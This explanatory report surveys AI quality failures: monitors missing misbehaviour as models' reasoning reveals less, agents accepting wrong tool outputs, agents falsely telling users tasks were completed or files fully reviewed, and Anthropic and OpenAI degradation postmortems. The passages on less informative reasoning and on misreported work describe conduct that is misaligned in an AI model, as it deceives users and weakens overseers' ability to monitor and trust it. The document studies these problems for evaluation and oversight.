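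An invented example shows how the two samples can give opposite results. Suppose that in 10,000 answers an old model makes 300 obvious errors, such as a dead link, and 700 subtle ones, such as a wrong date. Users report 90 of the obvious errors and 7 of the subtle ones. A new model makes half as many obvious errors but 50% more subtle ones, so the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. When tested on the 97 reported conversations, the new model repeats about 45 of the obvious errors and at most 7 of the subtle ones. Errors in the test therefore fall by nearly half, even though the new model is less accurate overall.

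Nothing suggests that this happened with GPT-5.5. The example shows only that a company can't rule it out using a score on reported errors alone, and also needs a random sample.

The GPT-6 Astra card also reports factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI adds a second score for whether the model repeats the error the user reported, and finds that Astra makes fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The second score can show whether a known fault has gone, but it can't detect a new one. OpenAI warns that error rates in this sample should be much higher than in real use. The card's section on factual errors gives no rate for ordinary traffic to compare with GPT-5's 4.8%, so it doesn't show how often Astra misinforms a typical user.

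### When the reasoning reveals less

OpenAI's grader counts a fabricated fact only when the model's reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue and its answer presents the statement as true. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would therefore get a better score while giving users the same answers.

In the test where a patient proposes a diagnosis, monitors had some trouble detecting the suggestion's influence on GPT-5.5. The model's reasoning often treated the suggestion warily, raised the possibility that it was a trap, and did not cite it as evidence, so the monitor reasonably reported no influence. Across many runs, however, GPT-5.5 chose a diagnosis more often when the patient had suggested it. OpenAI concluded that the reasoning had become a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

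The decline was broader with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter, less informative and sometimes empty reasoning. When Astra wrote at length, monitors did nearly as well as before on several tests, but not all. Astra can also complete harder tasks without any written reasoning.

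Astra is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (very roughly 750 words), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and its answer was correct. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, and are not evidence that it hides its reasoning from monitors in ordinary use.

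Sheahan and Carroll roughly measured what a monitor loses without the reasoning by regrading the WildChat answers with only the tool calls and final answers visible. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but for concealed uncertainty it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a monitor can check a false claim about a search against the record of the search, whereas a doubt that the model never mentions in its answer may appear only in its reasoning.

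In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fall of 53%. If the monitor had become half as likely to catch such behaviour, the flags would have fallen by about that much even with no change in behaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because serious misbehaviour here means acts such as deleting stored data without permission, which leave a record even if the reasoning is blank. In OpenAI's separate tests, monitors that read only Astra's actions and outputs did better than they had with Sol.

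Less serious flags are harder to interpret. They fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, and the types that became rarer included deception and concealed uncertainty. A monitor has less evidence of these two faults if the model leaves relevant information out of its written reasoning, so fewer such flags could mean that Astra is more candid with users or only that its reasoning reveals less.

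## AI agents that accept wrong results from their tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a booking system, and using each result to decide what to do next. In calculator hacking, a model gave a false impression of how it had used a working tool. An agent can also use a tool correctly and get a wrong result. The user may not notice the error, because users often read only the agent's final report and not the tool's results. If a tool returns a wrong figure without an error message and the agent accepts it, the error log stays empty and the user gets a confident answer with no hint of the problem.

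Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a live system in which a service that supplied user profiles began to time out occasionally. The software filled the gaps with old or default values instead of reporting a failure, and the next step approved requests as though the profiles were complete. Wrong approvals rose slightly for one group of requests, but the logs showed no failures. Engineers could find the problem only by comparing the times when the service was slow with changes in the decisions.

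It's uncertain how often this happens in ordinary use. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector on recorded responses from 427 real tools, after it had learned each tool's usual format. The detector flagged 0.80% of the responses, all of which had been marked as successful. Most of the flagged responses (62%) only contained an unexpected extra field, which may be harmless. But the detector checks mainly format, so it would miss an outdated price in the right format. The true rate of wrong results could therefore be higher or lower than 0.80%.

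### Four kinds of fault

Researchers can measure what agents notice by making a tool fail on purpose, which they call fault injection. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, did this in 24 multi-step tasks that used simulated systems, including a trading account and a travel-booking service. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways:

- The tool timed out.
- The tool was no longer available.
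- The tool rejected the call, as if one of its parameters had a new name.
- The tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

Only the last of these gives the agent no error message. Kraishan ran six models twice on every task, with each fault and with none, and repeated the whole set for two of the models with an extra instruction. Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable. In the rest, the agent never triggered the fault. Without knowing whether there was a fault, an AI judge read the tool's result and the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge agreed fairly well with a human coder (kappa 0.69).

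Agents treated explicit errors as problems in 91.3% of trials, with almost no difference between the three kinds of error. They treated plausible wrong values as problems in 58.8% of trials.

They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly. This baseline matters because an agent that complained about every result would score 100% on faults without detecting anything. Some of the complaints about wrong values would have occurred anyway. Suppose that agents really notice a share *d* of the faults and complain about the others at the usual rate:

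observed rate = *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.268

Then *d* is 88% for explicit errors and 44% for plausible wrong values, so agents missed more than half of the wrong values. This correction is rough because it assumes that groundless complaints are equally common in both kinds of trial, but the judge looked at the midpoint of fault-free trials, whereas the wrong values usually appeared near the start.

Even a careful agent would miss some of these faults. It can spot an error when a tool reports more fuel than a car's tank can hold, but a share price that is 20% too high may look normal.

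The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3, each tested in two versions, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to those.

### More changes of plan, fewer reported problems

Kraishan compared each model that reasons before it acts with an "instruct" model from the same family. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both kinds of model recovered from faults about equally often.

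Kraishan suggests that reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a result. But the judge counted only what the agent wrote, so a reasoning model that noticed a fault and changed its plan without mentioning the fault would count as having missed it. This could produce both differences, though the user would still not hear about the problem. The gap in detection also ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek (not statistically significant) to 16.6 for Qwen, so three pairs are too few to establish a rule about reasoning models.

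### Recovery when no two runs are alike

A trial counted as a recovery if the simulated system ended in the same state as when the same model did the task without a fault. Because the models don't make the same choices every time, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The baseline for recovery is therefore 63.3% rather than 100%. After a plausible wrong value, 60.4% of trials counted as recoveries, so wrong values made little measurable difference. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

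Kraishan points out that a check of the system's final state can miss a wrong answer. If a user asks for an account balance and the agent passes on a wrong figure, the account is unchanged, so the check would count this as a success even though the user now believes something false.

Developers can build the same weakness into their checks. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a production service that extracts values from datasheets, then searches the source for each quoted value. The service raises a flag if the search tool returns an error, but not if the search works and the value isn't there.

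### Whether a warning helps

Detection did not improve when Kraishan added a line to the prompt for the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected.

Earlier studies had more success. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's output, and sometimes warned them that the tool could be wrong and that they should check its output. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 400 tasks that required several tools. The table shows results for a wrong calculator output, a corrupted result that a retry would fix, and Kraishan's wrong values.

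| Study | Model | What it measured | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Correct answers | 46% | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 | Correct answers | 86% | 89% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tasks completed | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tasks completed | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| Zhu and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | Tasks completed | 9.5% | 9.25% |
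| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5 (both versions) | Wrong values noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |

The differences between the experiments probably explain much of this. A model can redo a sum to check a calculator, but it often has no independent way to check a balance or a price. Zhu and colleagues also used a much more specific prompt than Kraishan did. They told the agent to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong data types, and to stop and explain if a step was impossible. Many of their corrupted results were also obviously wrong, such as those that violated physics or were about something else. Telling an agent which faults to look for and what to do about them seems reasonable, but Gemini's 43.25% was still far below the 71.25% it achieved without faults.

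Warnings can also cause false alarms. When Sun and colleagues mixed correct calculator outputs with wrong ones, the smaller models tended to reject both after a warning. A company that measured only how many wrong results its agent caught would miss the correct results the agent rejected.

Training may work better than a warning, at least for explicit errors. Kraishan cites the PALADIN experiment, in which training raised agents' recovery rate for such errors from 23.75% to 89.86%. Making models larger seems to help less. Zhu and colleagues found that, among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 5 points in recovering from faults.

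### Pandey's seven failure modes

The incomplete profiles are one of seven failure modes that Pandey describes in systems that make decisions continuously. In the others:

- an early mistake spreads through later steps that each look correct;
- recommendations become repetitive;
- the same request gets different decisions through different channels;
- a correct decision comes with a wrong explanation;
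- the system skips steps under heavy load;
- the system gets better at earning clicks while users get less value from it.

Pandey compared these seven problems with five standard measures: accuracy, two scores for how closely a text resembles a reference answer, and two benchmarks. In Pandey's judgement, which was not based on trials, no measure would detect more than two of the seven, and those only partially or late. None would detect the incomplete tool data. Some of these judgements are unsurprising, since a score for textual similarity would not be expected to detect an outdated profile.

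Pandey's best-known result comes from a simulation, although Bajaj cites it as empirical data. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five weeks while the diversity of a system's recommendations fell from 0.200 to 0.030. Pandey built both trends into the simulation. Accuracy was held at that level by design, and diversity was defined as the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, with 100 outputs a week drawn from 20 categories at first and 3 at the end. The example shows that diversity can fall while accuracy holds steady, but it is not evidence of how often this happens. Pandey was also the independent annotator for Bajaj's study of incidents, as Bajaj discloses.

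### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also be wrong about its own work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, after each of which a program checked the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 616 of these failures, the agent told the customer that it had completed the action, such as a refund.

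Such false reports made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests agents make fewer false claims when the user can check them, though only the telecom setting allowed such checks, and it may have differed in other ways.

AI judges were poor at finding the false reports. A company that used the best judge to choose 10% of the conversations for review would find 13% of the false reports, hardly better than choosing at random. Advani found that judges treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple detector based on word patterns found 72% of the false reports, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse in a type of business it hadn't been trained on.

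The judges Advani tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also fairly old, but newer agents still misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. This second rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for the GPT-5.6 model called luna.

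Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for agents' work in general.

The unreliable tool can be another agent, since many systems let an agent delegate work to subagents and combine their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When the researchers required agents to delegate, the agents covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

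The best figure for real use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). They checked 435 of the agents' reports from programmers' sessions against records of what the agents had done, and 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of these claims were minor, so the figure is not the share of tasks that failed.

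Yang and colleagues also built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, compared with about 80% for the same model given a one-sentence request. The task differs from Advani's, but the result suggests that a recent judge with access to the work records can be much more useful than Advani's results imply.

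### What people catch

Yang and colleagues also traced cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong. In one, the agent said it had fixed a database error, but the user restarted the server and got the same error. Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's working time. These users could test the claim quickly, which is harder for someone who has only a long report to read.

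Experts often miss errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors planted in a scientific paper, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, and they rarely changed their own ratings even when they disagreed with the AI's.

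Another AI system can help reviewers find errors in agents' work. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in a research paper written by agents. The proportion of reported findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high among reviewers who could question an "audit agent" with access to the complete research records as among those who had only the paper and code. The ratio doesn't show how many errors the reviewers with the audit agent still missed. If an agent accurately reports a wrong tool result, comparing the report with the agent's records won't reveal the error. The auditor would have to repeat the call or consult another source.

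## When users complained and the tests showed nothing: Claude in 2025 and 2026

A test group of ChatGPT users approved of the faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. Users of Anthropic's Claude, by contrast, complained of worse answers in August 2025 and again from March 2026, while the company's tests showed no decline. The faults were real both times, and Anthropic eventually traced each wave of complaints to three separate causes and published a postmortem, an engineering account of what had gone wrong.

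### Wrong servers, stray characters and a missing token

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equally good answers on all of them. The faults of August 2025 were in this infrastructure, and the models had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers accidentally made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

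About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ = 0.30). In practice the chances weren't independent, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some people had problems for a whole session while others noticed nothing. Fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude through Google's cloud were misrouted.

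The second fault came from a wrong setting on the servers that use Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, Claude occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and someone who asked for code might find an obvious syntax error in it.

The third fault was harder to find. To write each token, a language model gives every candidate a probability and then picks at random among the more likely ones. Claude is too large for one chip, so several TPUs sort the candidates together. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped, because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem.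 The workaround had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results because of an error in Google's compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions.

In an invented example, a model should choose "Paris" as the next token with a probability of 90%, "Lyon" with 6% and "Nice" with 4%. If "Paris" is missing from the options, the other two probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and the model chooses "Lyon" 60% of the time. The sentence still reads well, and the server records the request as successful.

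This bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could change its behaviour. Anthropic confirmed it in the Haiku 3.5 model. The company later reversed the change for Opus 3, because users' reports fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 too, although it could not reproduce the bug in that model.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the problems this time to faults in the product software around the model, not in the servers. That software controls what instructions and history the model receives.

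On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money for people who returned to an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored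 text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The third change was a system prompt instruction for Claude to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regression, and shipped it on 16 April with the new model Opus 4.7. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

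| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, often for a whole session |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | No consistent symptom |
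| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Reasoning erased every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit | 16 April | 20 April | Poorer code |

The lower default effort doesn't really belong with the others, because internal tests had detected its effect. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, which Anthropic judged a worthwhile trade-off. Users disagreed, but most of them left the setting on medium even after Anthropic added notices about how to change it. They may have been content, or may never have connected the setting with the worse answers.

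### Why the faults got through

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. The company says its evaluations missed the 2025 decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding benchmark usually scores the finished program. If Claude introduces a syntax error and repairs it two steps later, the program passes, though a user would have seen the mistake and waited for the repair.

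In 2026, the worst bug occurred in sessions that had been idle for an hour, a condition the tests did not recreate. Anthropic calls this a corner case, and the bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by the company's own staff. But some customers often returned to idle sessions. Willison (2026), a programmer, wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

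Many Anthropic staff were also using versions of Claude Code that contained features under test, not the version customers had, and an internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug hard to reproduce. Staff who ran the public version could miss the bug too, because a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

The faults overlapped, which made each one harder to recognise. In 2025, the symptoms differed by model, chip and cloud service. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice about Opus 4.1 that Anthropic posted late that August. Anthropic attributed the problem to a server software update, since reversed, and dated it from 25 to 28 August. Those dates match the stray-character fault in Opus. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 did not peak until 31 August, so anyone who took the notice as the explanation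 for all the complaints would have stopped looking too early.

### The sample-size problem

Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The arithmetic shows how hard it would have been to detect the first fault in its early weeks with an ordinary benchmark.

Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of a benchmark's prompts right, and the fault hits 0.8% of requests and halves the success rate on those. The affected requests lose 40 percentage points, so the overall score falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 points. Even a model that was otherwise always right would lose only 0.4 points. Taking the larger figure to be generous, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is:

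n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here *p* is the normal success rate (0.8) and *d* is the fall to detect (0.004). The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons between equally good versions, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power). The formula gives about 157,000 prompts per version. For a fall of 3 points, which is what Anthropic later found if its 3% means percentage points, it gives about 2,800.

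| What the test measures | Fall in score | Prompts per version |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic in early August, on the generous assumption | 0.4 points | about 157,000 |
| A change like the length limit | 3 points | about 2,800 |
| All traffic in the worst hour, success halved on 16% of requests | 6.4 points | about 600 to 700 |
| Only the wrong servers | 40 points | about 20 |

Benchmarks are usually much smaller than 157,000 prompts. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, notes that with a few thousand items, even a 2-point gap between models is often within the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An engineer who trusted those standard errors could mistake noise for a decline.

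A company can't investigate every dip. If it runs 20 independent evaluations on a version that is exactly as good as the last, and treats any result beyond the 5% threshold as a warning, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The 3% drop of 2026 could also have been a false alarm. Anthropic found it on one evaluation out of a broader set and has not said how many evaluations there were or how many prompts each contained. However, the same drop appeared in two models, which makes a fluke less likely. Removing one line from a prompt is easy, so Anthropic was right to do it without waiting for better evidence.

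### Cheaper ways to find a small decline

The formula assumes that each version answers a different set of prompts. If both answer the same prompts, engineers can ignore those on which the results agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing improves precision without requiring more prompts.

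Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, developed a paired test at Amazon for this purpose. Suppose the old version gets *b* prompts right that the new one gets wrong, and the new version gets *c* right that the old one gets wrong. If the two are equally good, *b* and *c* should be about the same, like heads and tails. With 60 prompts lost and 40 gained, for example, the chance of a split at least that bad is about 3%. The number of prompts needed now depends on how often results flip in either direction:

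n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *f* ÷ d²

Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, sometimes on different chips or software, and found that tiny rounding errors flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of results. At those rates, detecting a 0.4-point fall takes about 6,400 to 13,700 prompts, plus about 2,000 to account for flips that the fault itself causes. In their trials, the test detected a fall of 0.29 points on about 20,000 questions, but a fall of 0.20 points was not significant.

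Those low flip rates depend on the model always choosing its most likely token. People normally use chatbots with some randomness, and when Kübler and colleagues added a moderate amount, about 20% of results flipped. At that rate, the paired test needs about 98,000 prompts, not many fewer than before. Engineers can reduce this noise by averaging several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which averaging 36 answers lets them detect differences about a quarter as large. That takes a lot of computing but may be cheaper than writing thousands of good new questions.

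Dropping questions whose results never flip in noisy runs also helps. In one benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kübler and colleagues found that nearly half got the same result in all ten noisy runs. The remaining questions accounted for 86% to 89% of the flips when the team tested two altered versions of the model.

No statistical method will help if the test prompts never reach the broken part of the system. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would have scored Sonnet 4 as normal in August 2025, however many prompts it contained. The most efficient approach is to send the same prompts to each group of servers separately. If the servers with the wrong configuration halved Claude's success rate, about 20 prompts sent to them would usually have exposed the drop.

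Engineers can also search for a particular symptom. Thai characters almost never belong in an answer to an English question, so a simple program can look for them in live traffic. If they appear in 4 of every 10,000 answers, checking 7,500 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But someone has to think of the symptom first. Anthropic added its test for unexpected characters only after users had seen them.

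### Why the complaints were hard to read

Complaint counts are noisy, as benchmark scores are. Suppose that users normally find 20% of Claude's answers unsatisfactory and send 1,000 complaints a week. If complaints rise in proportion to failures, a fault that lowers the success rate by 0.32 points would raise the weekly total to about 1,016, but random variation would commonly move it by 30 or more. At the worst hour's failure rate, the total would be about 1,320, an increase that should be noticed. Anthropic did see a spike in negative reports on 29 August but failed to connect them with that day's routine change to the servers.

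Complaints that a model has got worse also have a poor reputation. Willison thought the August 2025 incident was notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Many are impossible to investigate. In the forum thread *GPT-5.4 in Codex Feels Degraded*, about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a user writes that the model has been "dumb as a rock" for weeks, and the first reply asks for an example.

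People can sincerely report a decline when the model hasn't changed. They may have had a run of bad luck or moved on to harder tasks. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes the company's investigation into such complaints. Staff found that users had been connecting Codex to more and more outside tools, and that answers got worse when a long session forced the model to summarise and restart several times, which was happening more often. OpenAI concluded that shifts in behaviour and several smaller bugs explained the complaints, rather than a single large fault.

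One of those bugs made Codex switch languages in the middle of an answer and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also investigated complaints that Codex had become slow. Its measurements showed that response times had improved, but in some of the reported sessions the model kept retrying a task with longer and longer time limits, so those users did wait longer.

Users are much better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions found that Claude had begun to edit files before researching them. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives the same counts and links the decline to a February change that hid Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that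 this change affected only the display. Claude wrote the document benvanik posted from the user's logs, but it had already deleted most of those for January, the last month the user considered normal.

One user's account dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes described in Anthropic's postmortem. The user may have been wrong about the date, or the postmortem may be incomplete.

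A history of unfounded complaints is a reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies often call a complaint unfounded when their tests find nothing. The tests of August 2025 found nothing when there were three bugs. Codex had a similar problem. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran whenever Codex started had been causing trouble since a release on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI's investigation, published on 31 October, missed it. In January 2026 johnzfitch reported the cause, with benchmarks and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. The fault can't explain complaints made before October, but some of the later ones may have been justified.

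### Privacy and diagnosis

To reproduce a fault, an engineer needs an example, ideally with the exact prompt, the time and the server. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers knew that users were unhappy, but the company's limits on reading unreported conversations often prevented them from examining the answers that had upset those users.

Aggregate analysis partly solves this problem. Anthropic used a method designed to protect users' privacy to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Such a study might show that sessions had become longer or more repetitive, but it is less likely to reveal that one server had dropped one token.

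With users' permission, their reports supply the missing details. During the 2026 complaints, a user gave Cherny the reference numbers of five reported conversations. Writing again as bcherny, he said he had read all five and could rule out the lower default effort as the cause, because every request had used high effort. He said Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and had been correct on the turns with deep reasoning. He suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to think at each turn, which is not among the three causes in the postmortem.

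During its Codex investigation, OpenAI changed the "/feedback" command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic says that people who used its own "/feedback" command, or posted reproducible examples online, made it possible to find the 2026 faults.

User reports are least helpful for faults that still read well. Users are less likely to report a dropped token that turns "Paris" into "Lyon" than a Thai greeting in an English answer.

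### The remedies and whether they worked

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish working from broken servers. It promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this helped. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could confirm immediately that the servers were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to discover that they were the cause. But the new faults were in the product software, where server tests would not find them. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, and at first its evaluations again failed to reproduce the problems.

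In its 2026 postmortem, Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. This would probably have caught the length limit, since engineers eventually found the problem that way. Anthropic also promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. A longer trial alone would not have been enough, because the length limit had already gone through weeks of testing with the wrong evaluations.

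More of Anthropic's staff will also use the public version of Claude Code. This should expose some faults sooner, but the caching bug was hard to see even in that version.

Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the caching bug. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is promising, although the engineers already knew which change to examine. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms, and it would be much less useful if they were frequent.

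The evidence since April 2026 is thin. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counteract them and reported better results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak support because it rests on one person judging their own fix. Users also continued to complain of decline. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects angry comments from the first days of September about Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5.1, among others. However, the site exists to document the drawbacks of AI, and people may dislike a new model without having found a fault in it. A record of the faults that the new tests caught before release would be far more informative.

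### Similar incidents at other developers

In May 2026, OpenAI had a shorter incident of the same kind. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that on 15 May OpenAI began investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". It applied a fix just over eight hours later. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, as saying that two issues could explain a decline over about 48 hours. OpenAI published no postmortem, so outsiders don't know what the issues were or whether any internal check detected them.

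openclaweco's *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises the Chinese developer's much fuller account of a fault in its GLM-5 models. Users who gave the models complex programming tasks reported garbled text, repetition and strange characters, but Zhipu's engineers could not reproduce these in a standard test environment. The fault appeared only when they simulated the live system under heavy load, and then in just 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. Under that load, the servers were reusing memory before earlier work had finished with it.

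Zhipu then found a way to detect the fault without reading the text. To save time, its servers use a quick method to guess the next few tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. If the model accepts unusually few, its memory is probably corrupted, and if it accepts nearly all of them, it may be stuck in a loop. A monitor now stops an answer when the acceptance figures cross either limit. According to the summary, repairing the memory fault cut the rate of anomalies from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%. The first figure is far lower than 3 to 5 in 10,000, so either the simulated load was much heavier than normal or one of the numbers is wrong. Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of such requests a day, so even the lower rate could mean hundreds of bad answers daily.

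Sometimes users notice a change because the company has given them a different model. In February 2026, a programmer using GPT-5.3-Codex found that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. As the programmer explains in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. A safety check had probably caused the switch. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes OpenAI as planning to notify users when its cybersecurity checks moved them to another model, so at that point some users were being moved without notice.

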